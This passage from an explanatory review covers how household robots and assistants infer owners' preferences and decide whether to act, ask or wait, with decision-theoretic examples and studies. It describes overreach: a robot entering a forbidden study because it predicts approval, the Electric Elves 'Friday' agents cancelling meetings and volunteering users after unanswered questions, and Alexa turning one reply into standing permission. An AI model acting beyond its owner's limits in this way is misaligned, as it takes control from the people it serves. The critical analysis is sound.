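An owner can also give the robot a few examples of where things go. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn such examples into rules. If the owner types that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and that dark purple and black shirts go in the closet, the model summarises this as "light-coloured clothes in the drawer, dark-coloured clothes in the closet". The robot can then put a beige shirt in the drawer.

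Across 96 written scenarios, the model chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects. Its accuracy fell to 78.5% without first summarizing the examples and to 45.6% with no examples, so common sense alone is a poor guide to where a particular person keeps things. A real robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object the overhead camera had located, so the robot's failures came from seeing and handling the objects.

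Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange household objects online, six times each, in settings such as a pantry or a fridge. People's arrangements varied more from one attempt to the next than those of rule-based characters. One person moved the peanut butter from shelf to shelf but kept it near the bread, which was apparently what mattered to them.

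Ramachandruni and Chernova's system combines earlier examples with the current state of the furniture, and allows for objects with more than one acceptable place. It matched the person's own placement 59% of the time. A version of TidyBot working from one earlier arrangement scored 44%, and a system that used only the current state scored 31% in unfamiliar kinds of furniture. This measure is strict, since another shelf may also have been acceptable. The 108 online raters who compared the systems' arrangements tolerated most variations.

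A tidying robot also has to recognise which objects to leave alone. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, trained a small model for each owner and used a language model only for objects whose placement was uncertain. This system scored 61% on Ramachandruni and Chernova's test. They then built a harder test with simulated owners, room-sized settings and some objects that the owner wanted left unplaced. The system correctly left 47% of those objects alone, compared with 22% for the language model by itself, and found the right place for 25% of the others.

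Those tests used older language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Xu and colleagues tested newer ones on preferences about where things go and what order to do chores in. Each model received three demonstrations from a simulated home and an incomplete instruction for a new scene. The table gives the range for Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Error is the number of steps one would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one.

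| What the model had to work from | Error, placement rules | Error, order of chores |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.1–8.7 | 21.5–24.5 |
| Demonstrations, with the preference put into words first | 2.3–4.3 | 12.1–13.8 |
| The correct preference, supplied | 0.1–0.2 | 9.2–10.2 |

For placement rules, the models plan almost perfectly when given the owner's preference, and nearly all the error comes from inferring it. Having the models write the preference down before they plan removes at least half of that error, as summarising did for TidyBot. It also lets an owner read a preference such as "wash fruit before cutting it" and object. For the order of chores, the models make many errors even when given the correct preference.

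### Learning from a push

Owners also reveal preferences by stepping in. Engineers used to treat a push on a robot's arm as a disturbance, so the arm gave way and then returned to its old path. In 2017 Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence. Their robot works out the path the person seems to want, compares it with the path it had planned, and updates its weights:

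new θ = old θ + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose it is carrying a mug 60 cm above the table and the owner pushes its arm down to 20 cm. The corrected path is lower, so the weight on height falls, and the robot replans the rest of the movement closer to the table.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried this on a real arm. They pushed the learning arm less hard and for less time than one that returned to its old path. They rated the learning arm much higher for understanding what they wanted (5.1 out of 7, against 1.7), but found it no more predictable. Bajcsy and colleagues had chosen the preferences and shown participants the movement to aim for. The study therefore measured how well people can convey an assigned preference, and is weaker evidence that the robot would have learned their own preferences.

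When a person pushes a robot to correct it, the push is ambiguous. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people correct robots imprecisely, so the robot must avoid learning things they didn't intend. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) describe a person dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge and lengthens its path, and the person could have intended any of these changes.

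Ngui and colleagues propose that the person move the laptop while the robot repeats the same motion, so that only the laptop can explain the change. In a simulated scene with a cup beside the laptop, one of their models learned roughly the right rule from moved objects, while from pushes, none learned that the laptop was what mattered. The researchers supplied all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested whether owners would find it natural to correct a robot by moving objects.

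A simpler remedy is to let the owner explain herself. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined each push with a spoken or written remark, which a language model turned into a suggested change in the weights. In a simulated arm task, the error in the learned weights fell from 0.102 with pushes alone to 0.044 with both. Updating from the remark alone did as well, although the language model still had a description of the push. But when 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car, the combination beat either source alone. They tended to say things like "move to the right lane", which gives the manoeuvre without the reason.

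More corrections don't always help a robot learn its owner's preferences. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections for preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The paper's method maintained its performance over a sequence of corrections, while the methods it was compared with got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

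A robot can also learn from when a person corrects it. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a real robot arm. They could predict the timing well with a model that assumed people's opinion of the movement fell steadily until they intervened. Comparing the corrected movement with the one it replaced worked better for inferring the person's goal. They also take a correction to mean only that the new movement is better than the old one. An owner who grabs a tilting cup to stop a spill, for example, may not be showing the robot how she likes her tea carried.

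### Does behaviour show what people want?

All these methods rely on some version of the claim that what people do shows what they want. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The owner has preferences that stay the same long enough for a robot to learn them.
2. She mostly chooses what she prefers, and her mistakes are random.
3. The robot knows what her options were and what each would have cost her.
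4. She chooses as she would if the robot weren't there.
5. So, with enough of her choices, the robot can work out what she prefers.

The conclusion is reasonable if the premises are true, at least for the features the robot can measure. In an ordinary home, each premise is sometimes false.

Preferences change. An owner who finishes a long novel may no longer want a book on the sofa. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same within an episode, and Collin and Ayub leave longer-term change to future work. Giving recent behaviour more weight would help the robot respond to change but leave it with less evidence. If it counted only the last two weeks in the book example, it would typically stay below 80% however long it watched. An owner may also have no view on where the book belongs until somebody asks. Xu and colleagues draw on psychological research suggesting that people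 partly construct their preferences as they choose.

Habit is an awkward guide to what an owner wants, because it may have started for no reason she would now endorse. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind where people keep things: practicality, keeping similar things together, common sense and "habitual convenience". Still, habits seem to be worth something in themselves. Someone who has kept tea towels by the back door for ten years will be annoyed to find them elsewhere, even if she never chose the spot. This makes habit decent evidence about what to leave alone, but much weaker evidence that she would welcome more of the same.

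Weakness of will causes bigger problems for inference because its errors all go in the same direction. Suppose the owner wants the book shelved but, once she has sat down, leaves it out on 80% of evenings, while the robot assumes that an owner who wants it shelved would leave it out on 60%. More evidence then makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer, and after 35 evenings it is about 96% sure. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar case in which a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a large one. Under the noisily rational model, her choice implies that the large reward can't be worth much more to her than the small one.

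The best way to handle an owner's irrationality is to model it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a way to infer a person's preferences together with her false beliefs and biases. *Human irrationality* found in simulation that a person's mistakes can even help the robot infer what she wants, if the robot has an accurate model of them. In the same simulations, using the wrong model of her irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

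Probably no one has the right model of how preferences produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the real relationship is much more complex than any of the standard models. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded from a mathematical analysis that a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred preferences. How often this would happen in a kitchen is an open question, but the possibility is a good reason to distrust a robot's 96% confidence.

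Constraints are easier to handle in principle. One of Collin and Ayub's simulated owners keeps everything within reach on low and middle shelves. A real owner might do this because of a bad shoulder, and might be happy to keep the roasting tin on the top shelf now that a robot can fetch it. The robot can include the effort of reaching in its model, just as the book example includes the effort of getting up. But it first has to find out about the shoulder, which it can't do from a record of where things are kept.

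The robot's presence may also change how its owner behaves. An owner who knows that a camera is recording her evenings, or that a remote operator may look in, might shelve the book for appearances, and the robot would then learn how she wants to be seen. She may relax as she gets used to it, though the studies above don't test this. The evidence Shah and colleagues use, the state of the home on the robot's first day, is less affected by this problem because it dates from before anyone was performing for the robot, but it becomes less current over time.

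The robot's help also distorts the record of the owner's choices. Once it shelves the book every night, she no longer makes the choice it was learning from. The robot can log its own moves and ignore them, but it must still interpret her leaving the book on the shelf. Suppose the effort of putting the book back on the sofa lowers her utility by 1, and β is 1. She would then leave it on the shelf half the time if she prefers the sofa by 1, and 88% of the time if she prefers the shelf by 1. If the robot initially considers these two preferences equally likely, seeing her leave the book there one night raises the probability that she wanted it shelved to only about 64%. The robot would learn more by not moving the book for a few evenings, or by asking her.

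## Choosing between acting, asking and waiting

When a robot's owner may want something done, the robot can act, ask her first, or wait. The right choice depends on how likely she is to want it done, how bad a mistake would be for her, and how much she minds being asked.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email software. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step.) When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It then left her alone, asked whether she wanted an appointment, or filled one in, depending on the expected value of each option. The same reasoning works for a household robot deciding whether to help in the kitchen.

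### The rule and its numbers

As before, p is the probability that the owner wants the action. G is what she gains if the robot does something she wants, L is what she loses if it does something she doesn't want, and c is what a question costs her. If she answers correctly, which real owners won't always do, the three options are worth:

acting = pG − (1 − p)L

asking = pG − c

waiting = 0

Suppose the robot finds a jar of greyish paste at the back of the fridge. It looks spoiled, and the robot is 70% sure the owner would want it thrown out. Throwing it out is worth 10 to her if she wants it gone and −20 if she doesn't, and being asked a question is worth −1. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and waiting is worth 0, so the robot should ask.

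Asking is better than waiting when pG > c, that is, when p > c/G. Acting is better than asking when the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − p)L, is less than c, that is, when p > 1 − c/L. With these numbers, the robot should wait if p is below 0.10, ask if it is between 0.10 and 0.95, and act if it is above 0.95.

Now suppose the jar might hold a sourdough starter that the owner has kept alive for ten years, so a mistake would mean a loss of 200. The robot should throw it out unasked only if p is above 0.995. At 70%, acting is worth −53 and asking is still worth 6. The larger loss means that the robot should keep asking even when it is nearly sure, but it doesn't change the point at which the robot should start asking, since that depends only on c and G. Mistakes often carry larger losses when the owner can't undo them, as she could if the robot put a mug in the wrong cupboard.

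| Act | G | L | c | Wait below | Act unasked above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear away a cup | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Throw out ordinary food | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| The same, while the owner is on a call | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Throw out a possible sourdough starter | 10 | 200 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The robot should never ask about the cup, because asking is as much trouble for the owner as clearing the cup could save. It should choose between acting and waiting, using the same two-thirds threshold as before. In general, asking is never the best option when c exceeds GL/(G + L).

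Horvitz's own version is more general. It gives a separate value to each of six outcomes, so it can count the harm of waiting when the person wants help, such as when a pan is about to boil over. The simpler rule includes that harm in G.

### Why the probability must be calibrated

The rule works only if the robot's estimates of p are calibrated, so that, for example, the owner wants the action on 90% of the occasions when the robot puts the probability at 90%. Suppose the robot reports 97% for jars that she wants thrown out only 80% of the time. It acts, which is worth 4 on average, when asking would have been worth 7. If it reports 99.9% for jars that might be starter, and she wants those thrown out only 80% of the time too, it acts and loses 32 on average.

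A threshold as high as 0.995 makes the robot's calibration hard to check. To be 95% sure that the robot is wrong less than once in 200 cases, someone would have to observe about 600 similar cases in a row without a mistake. At one doubtful jar a day, that would take more than a year and a half. It therefore seems sensible for a robot always to ask before it throws away something that may be irreplaceable, however high its confidence score.

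One simple way to decide when a robot should ask for help is to have a language model state how sure it is. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested this in simulation with six open vision-language models. A robot arm had failed at a task, for example by dropping an object, and the model had to choose a repair or first ask a simulated person, who gave the right cause 80% of the time. The test penalised a wrong repair ten times as heavily as a right one, and a question three times as heavily. With these penalties, a model should ask whenever its own diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right.

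The models' stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right. One gave 50% for every dropped object and another gave 100%. They also didn't account for the penalty for asking a question. Three asked every time, even at a penalty of 10, when asking is never worthwhile. These models have only 7 to 16 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models now available. Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring how often a model is right about each type of failure and using that figure as p, instead of the model's stated confidence.

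The models could also consult the robot's own sensors. Camera images revealed the cause of a slip only about 55% of the time, but a classifier using force readings from the wrist and gripper was right 99% of the time. Once asking questions carried a high penalty, checking these readings first was the best choice for four of the six models. Similarly, a kitchen robot could read the date on a milk carton before asking anyone, but it couldn't learn from the date whether the owner is saving sour milk for pancakes.

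### Asking when more than one option remains

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning a model's unreliable confidence into a rule with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

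A language model first reads a description of the scene and suggests four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each letter a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the software corrects for them with a calibration set of 400 similar scenes in which a person has marked the right option. Each scene gets a score:

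score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right option)

The software sorts the scores from the N scenes from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept. For 400 scenes and a failure rate of 15%, this is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the model gave the right option a probability of at least 0.2 in about 85% of the scenes, so 0.2 becomes the cutoff. In practice, Ren and colleagues set ε slightly lower in case the calibration set is unrepresentative.

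In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, and everything else falls below the cutoff. The robot then asks which bowl the person meant. If only one option had remained, the robot would have gone ahead without asking. The new scene comes from the same source as the other 400, so its right option has the same 85% chance of passing the cutoff. For a task with several steps, the software scores each example by its worst step, which extends the guarantee to the whole plan.

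Ren and colleagues tried this on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of correct plans 85% of the time. The robot's plans were right 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked for help, and it asked in 67% of trials. With GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased towards some letters regardless of what they stood for, the plans still met the target, but the robot would have asked 86% of the time.

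The guarantee covers only the robot's plans, and the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. The guarantee also assumes that the description of the scene is accurate, that the person answers truthfully, and that new scenes resemble the calibration set. Because it is an average, a robot could meet an 85% target while getting every metal bowl wrong, provided metal bowls are rare. The method also ignores L, so it uses the same cutoff for a bowl on the wrong shelf as for a fire in the microwave.

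Homes also change, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that conformal guarantees don't strictly hold once the surroundings, people's behaviour or the hardware drift away from the calibration data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related point about tasks with many steps, where each situation depends on the one before. An owner who falls ill for ten days might behave differently enough to weaken the guarantee, and she is unlikely to label another 400 scenes while she is ill. Labelling took Ren and colleagues between an hour and a half and four hours.

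Their robot also always had an instruction to follow. A robot that helps unprompted would need "leave it alone" as an option, and its calibration set would need many examples of times when the owner wanted no help.

### Stricter targets and more questions

Later researchers have mostly tried to reach the same reliability with fewer questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model to leave fewer options above the cutoff. In a simple grid world, where the robot fetches keys, balls and boxes, this cut the share of steps at which it asked from 12.7% to 9.7%, with a target of 95%. Their results with other targets show how quickly reliability becomes expensive:

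| Target success rate | Steps at which the robot asks | Tasks finished without a question |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

When a robot asks at one step in ten, about half of all tasks involve at least one question, because a task has many steps.

A robot may need help because it can't tell what the owner wants or because it can't do the job. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes between these problems. It samples ten possible movements, predicts how each would turn out, and has a vision-language model compare the outcomes with the instruction. If someone asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of her dominant hand, the robot asks which hand that is. If none of the movements would work, it asks her to guide the arm. In a test with a real arm sorting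 cups, people had to step in for 6% of the movement, compared with 16% for a robot that asked whenever its control models gave conflicting outputs. When the vision-language model reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, it judged almost everything ambiguous and, in some versions, the robot asked nearly every time.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold for asking according to whether the whole task succeeded. Their simulated robots met the target in 11 of 12 settings. For one of the three models they tested, help raised the average success rate from 63% to 72%, while the same amount of help at random moments raised it only to 66%. But the robot using that model asked for help at 49% of its decision points, and the "expert" that answered was another trained model, which can't tire of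 questions as a person might. The threshold also has to be set again whenever the robot adds new examples to its memory.

These tests treat each task separately. In *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot helps simulated people in their homes over several days, with a limited budget of questions. The researchers score it as follows:

score = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

Some versions were accurate largely because they asked so often. The best learned versions were about as accurate with fewer questions, and often relied more on information they already had about the person as the days went by. However, the formula gives a robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time a score of 0.60, while one that asks at every step and is always right scores only 0.50. That may be fair for fetching napkins, but not for throwing out food. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their formula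 gives every question the same penalty, and it also ignores how serious a mistake would be.

### What a question costs

In the rule, c is a single number, but in a home it changes from minute to minute. Patel and Chernova count the effort of dealing with the robot among the owner's costs, which they say are hard to measure because they depend on the person and the situation. They also cite studies in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits by watching to one that needed constant instruction.

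If the owner is on a call, the penalty for asking might be 4 instead of 1. The robot should then ask about ordinary food only if p is between 0.40 and 0.80, as the table shows. It leaves more things alone, which is what she would want, but it also throws out more food without asking. Waiting until the call is over is usually better, since most jars can stay in the fridge for another hour. LookOut also delayed its offers of help, based on Horvitz's measurements of how long people spent reading a message before they were ready for help. If nobody answered, it disappeared.

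Asking too often may also make the answers worthless. An owner who faces thirty requests a day may start saying yes without listening, which people often call approval fatigue. A question then has the same result as acting, with an interruption added:

pG − (1 − p)L − c

For the jar in the fridge, this is 1 − 1 = 0, so the robot would do better to act without asking. For the possible starter, it is −54. Even a question about a cup uses some of the attention the owner needs for the question about the starter.

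The best large-scale evidence on how people supervise machines that act for them comes from software agents, programs that use tools to carry out tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action. New users turned off these approvals completely in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems.

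That interpretation is plausible, but the study can't measure approval fatigue directly because it doesn't show whether people read the requests they approve. It also compares users with different amounts of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic notes that some users may have been changing a default they didn't like.

Owners will probably also move away from approving every step, since few people will want to approve each plate a robot handles. It is less clear that watching for trouble would work in a home. A programmer sits at the screen where the agent is working and can usually restore an earlier version of a file. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by software agents, Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. The share is probably higher for housework, because cutting a vegetable or shrinking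 a jumper can't be undone. The owner may also be at work when it happens.

### Fixed levels or a rule for each act

An older approach is to decide in advance how much freedom a machine has. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in their work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. At level 7 it acts and then tells her, and at level 10 it ignores her. Patel and Chernova's levels instead measure how much the robot has to work out for itself, so a robot at their level 2 could ask before every move or never ask at all.

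No single level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale suits a whole household. A robot fixed at level 5 would ask about every cup, while one fixed at level 7 would throw out the starter and only then tell the owner. Horvitz's rule avoids both problems because the robot chooses whether to act, ask or wait separately for each task. But with a fixed level, the owner knows in advance what the robot will do and doesn't have to trust its estimate of p.

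It is probably best to set a fixed level for each kind of act where a mistake would be serious, and use the rule for everything else. An owner might have the robot always ask before it throws anything away, but let it use its judgement about cups. LookOut already gave people some of this control by letting them enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

### Between asking and acting

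A robot can also announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless the owner objects, as at level 6. The main difference from asking is that the robot throws the jar away if she doesn't answer, whereas it would leave the jar alone after an unanswered question. Suppose she hears and responds to 80% of announcements, and each interruption reduces the value by 0.2. For ordinary food at p = 0.9, announcing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 − 0.2 = 8.4, compared with 8 for asking and 7 for acting unannounced. For the possible starter, announcing is worth only 4.8, compared with 8 for asking, because she won't hear one announcement in five.

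Another option is to do something similar that she can easily undo. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but getting it right. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. The robot could similarly move the jar to a tray of things to throw out. Suppose this is worth 9.5 if she wants the jar gone and −1 if she doesn't. The 9.5 is less than the value of throwing the jar out immediately because the jar takes up space for another day. At 70%, moving it is worth 0.7 × 9.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.35, slightly more than asking. The result is the same for the possible starter, as long as she looks at the tray before anyone empties it.

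The robot can also save its questions for one time of day. If a conversation inconveniences the owner by 1 unit and each item adds 0.2, asking five questions together inconveniences her by 2 units instead of 5, or 0.4 per question. This reduction widens the range in which the robot should ask about ordinary food from 0.10–0.95 to 0.04–0.98, so it does less without permission. But she may say yes to everything if the list is long, and some things can't wait until evening. If she leaves the milk out after breakfast, the robot should put it in the fridge immediately and ask her later whether to throw it out.

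## When help becomes overreach

Overreach is help that the owner did not want or had not authorised. A robot can overreach even if it estimates probabilities well and asks when it should. It may guess wrong, guess right about something the owner wanted to do herself, reveal that it knows something private, or do something she hadn't permitted. These problems need different remedies, and better prediction solves only the first.

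### Four kinds of overreach

The simplest case of overreach is a wrong guess. The robot makes coffee at seven because its owner drinks it then every day, but this morning she is fasting before a blood test. The decision may still have been reasonable, since even a well-calibrated robot is sometimes wrong. Access to her calendar would help, and so would requiring the robot to be more confident before it acts.

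A robot can also correctly predict that its owner wants a job done but miss that she wants to do it herself. Suppose two neighbours both water their tomatoes at six, one as a chore and the other for pleasure. A robot that waters both sets of plants helps the first neighbour but deprives the second of something she enjoys. In the rule for acting, asking and waiting, p therefore has to be the probability that the owner wants the robot to do the job, which can be much lower than the probability that she wants it done. The robot can't learn the difference from her routine, because the neighbour who enjoys watering may well be the more regular of the two.

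Other help is unwelcome because of what it reveals. Suppose the owner is pregnant and has told nobody, but the robot has inferred it from the vitamins in the bathroom and the wine she no longer drinks. At dinner it pours her water instead of wine. If she is alone, she may be grateful, or uneasy that a machine has inferred it, but if her mother is at the table, the water may reveal her pregnancy. Similarly, if the robot puts a lender's final demand on top of the post instead of sorting the letters by date, it shows her what it has concluded about her finances.

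A more accurate robot would make more of these inferences. Engineers could teach it to hide them, for example by pouring water for everyone. That would keep the owner's secret from her mother, but also make it harder for the owner to find out what the robot had inferred.

Finally, a robot can overreach by going beyond what its owner has allowed. Suppose she has told it to stay out of her study. It starts to rain, the study window is open, and the robot goes in and shuts it. She wanted the window shut, didn't care who did it, and had nothing private on the desk. If she had never put the study off limits, this would have been ordinary help. Spending her money without permission is the same kind of overreach.

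If the robot ignores a limit whenever it predicts that its owner would approve, the limit protects her only when the prediction is right. That is a problem even if no harm was done and a sensible housekeeper would have gone in too. The case for going in is stronger when she can't be reached and the damage would be serious, which is a reason to agree on exceptions in advance.

### Assistants that made commitments

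The difference between a wrong guess and an unauthorised act is clear only if the owner has said what she permits. It becomes less clear when software infers permission or takes silence for it. An early example is the Electric Elves project, which gave almost a dozen people at the University of Southern California their own software assistants, called Friday, from June to December 2000. Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for a research talk, order lunch, and post the user's location on a web page.

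*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong. The first version of Friday recorded a dozen or so facts about each decision and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It learned one set of if-then rules from the first answer and another from the second, so it was predicting both what the user would choose and whether the user would let it decide alone.

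When the rules told Friday to consult the user, it waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. Pynadath's Friday then cancelled the weekly research meeting because he hadn't answered in time. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director and also volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. Another user's Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

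The cancelled meetings and the unwanted talk were wrong guesses, and Scerri and colleagues blame some of them on rules learned from too few examples. The talk and the weekly meeting also raise a problem of permission, because Friday asked, got no answer and acted anyway. With the repeated delays, Friday applied its rule correctly each time, but the rule ignored the nuisance to the other attendees.

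Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence of steps. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and only then decide. To compare sequences, it calculated how much a decision would be worth at each moment:

value of a decision at time t = expected quality of the decision − cost of waiting until t

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's only 2, because Friday is often wrong. The user replies within five minutes half the time, and keeping colleagues waiting for a reply subtracts 3. If Friday decides immediately, the result is worth 2. If it asks first and decides only when there is no reply, the result is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 3 = 3. If it postpones the meeting before asking, nobody has to wait, but the postponement lowers the value by 1, so the result is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 5.

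Because the new version planned ahead, it could choose one long delay over fifty short ones. Users could also forbid particular actions, regardless of its calculations. Scerri and colleagues report that Friday's decisions were consistently sensible over months of use, though they were judging their own system. A later account of the project, *Electric Elves* (2008), lists privacy and social norms among the problems the team had not anticipated. Better planning would not have solved those, since a web page that accurately shows someone's location can still reveal more to colleagues than that person would like.

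### Thermostats and lights

Learning thermostats brought similar problems into the home. The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, took about a week to build a heating and cooling schedule from its owners' adjustments, and then kept revising it. If it sensed no movement for about two hours, it treated the house as empty and changed the temperature to save energy. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought a Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

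One man turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat. His Nest thermostat recorded the change correctly but treated it as a new daily habit, because it could not detect that the change was for a guest. In February 2012 he had said the thermostat worked well, but by August he found it "too controlling" and was thinking of removing it.

Most participants were still satisfied with the Nest, largely because it was attractive and they could control it from a phone. They were also an unusually favourable group, since most were keen on new technology and had chosen to buy the Nest. Owners could edit the schedule or turn the learning off, and some devised workarounds. Yang and Newman suggest letting people flag a change as an exception so that the device doesn't learn from it. The owner of a household robot might only need to say "just while my daughter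 is here".

In 2018 Amazon introduced Hunches, a feature that lets its voice assistant, Alexa, infer habits from how people use their devices. If someone said goodnight with a light still on, Alexa would offer to turn it off and wait for a yes, according to TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*. In January 2021, Tech Brew reported that users could now let Alexa act on a hunch without asking.

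Amazon put some limits on this. Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off* explains that suggestions are on by default, but customers have to turn on automatic actions separately. Grossman (2020), in *Now Available*, adds that turning on a thermostat's own schedule turns Hunches off for that thermostat. An explicit instruction therefore takes priority over an inferred habit, which seems a good rule for robots too.

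In another, less reassuring example from Amazon, someone who turns off the kitchen light at ten every night leaves it on one evening. Alexa can ask whether she wants it off and, if she says yes, turn it off every night from then on. This saves her from answering the same question each night, but it also turns her answer about one evening into a standing permission. A month later, Alexa might turn off a light she had left on for a teenager who is out late.

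Alexa started one in four smart-home interactions by 2021 (Amazon, *Our Vision*, 2021) and 40% of smart-home actions by 2023 (Amazon, 2023). The earlier figure includes Routines, which customers can set up themselves, and the later one probably does too. Neither figure measures how often Alexa acted on an inference or how often people undid what it had done.

Unwanted talk seems to have annoyed people more than unwanted switching. In *Alexa, stop spamming me. Hey Google, you too*, the technology journalist Higginbotham (2021) complained about unsolicited tips and product suggestions but found Hunches helpful. One of her listeners asked Alexa for the weather in Philadelphia, where he was going to visit his new granddaughter, and it offered to sell him toys. This may have been a coincidence, but he had no easy way to tell. A robot can therefore seem to have made an intrusive inference even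 when it hasn't.

### How much initiative people accept

*The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) tested four degrees of initiative in a laboratory. Forty-two people, mostly students, planned two do-it-yourself projects with help from NAO, a small humanoid robot. Depending on the group, the robot waited for a request, mentioned that it had advice, suggested an option, or chose an option for the person.

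Participants rated the robot that mentioned its advice as more competent and more reliable than the one that chose for them. Both differences were very large, at about 1.3 standard deviations, but each group had only ten or eleven people, so the true effects may well be smaller. The best approach also depended on the task. For the easier project, the robot that mentioned its advice seemed more competent than the one that waited for a request. For the harder one, people rated both of these robots as more reliable than the one that decided for them. Kraus and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of a robot shopping assistant by Peng and colleagues, in which people found a medium level of initiative most helpful, where the robot guessed what they needed and let them confirm it.

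People may accept more initiative from a robot that fetches things than from one that makes choices. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to build a coloured tower from memory in three ways: alone, with a robot that helped on request, and with a robot that brought bricks and pointed out errors unasked. The robot's help made them slower, yet 67% preferred the proactive version and 78% found it the most useful. With so few people, the true share who prefer it could be from about 40% to 87%.

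People can prefer a proactive robot and still want to control it. In another experiment with 18 people, *Initiative in Robot Assistance*, participants worked most smoothly with a robot that helped whenever it could, but they preferred to decide when it should help. *When May I Help You?* (2026) tested a humanoid with pairs of people in an escape room. The proactive robot interacted far more often, but pairs whose robot waited to be asked had a somewhat higher success rate. People who had used language models before also solved the early puzzles faster with the robot that waited.

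In the largest experiments, Harari and Amir (2025, *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*) asked American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation in an office, with help from a colleague or from AI. Participants rated how much the help threatened their view of themselves, using statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and how willing they would be to accept it. The first four rows below come from an experiment with 761 people, and the last three from one with 571.

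| Imagined help | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, on request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
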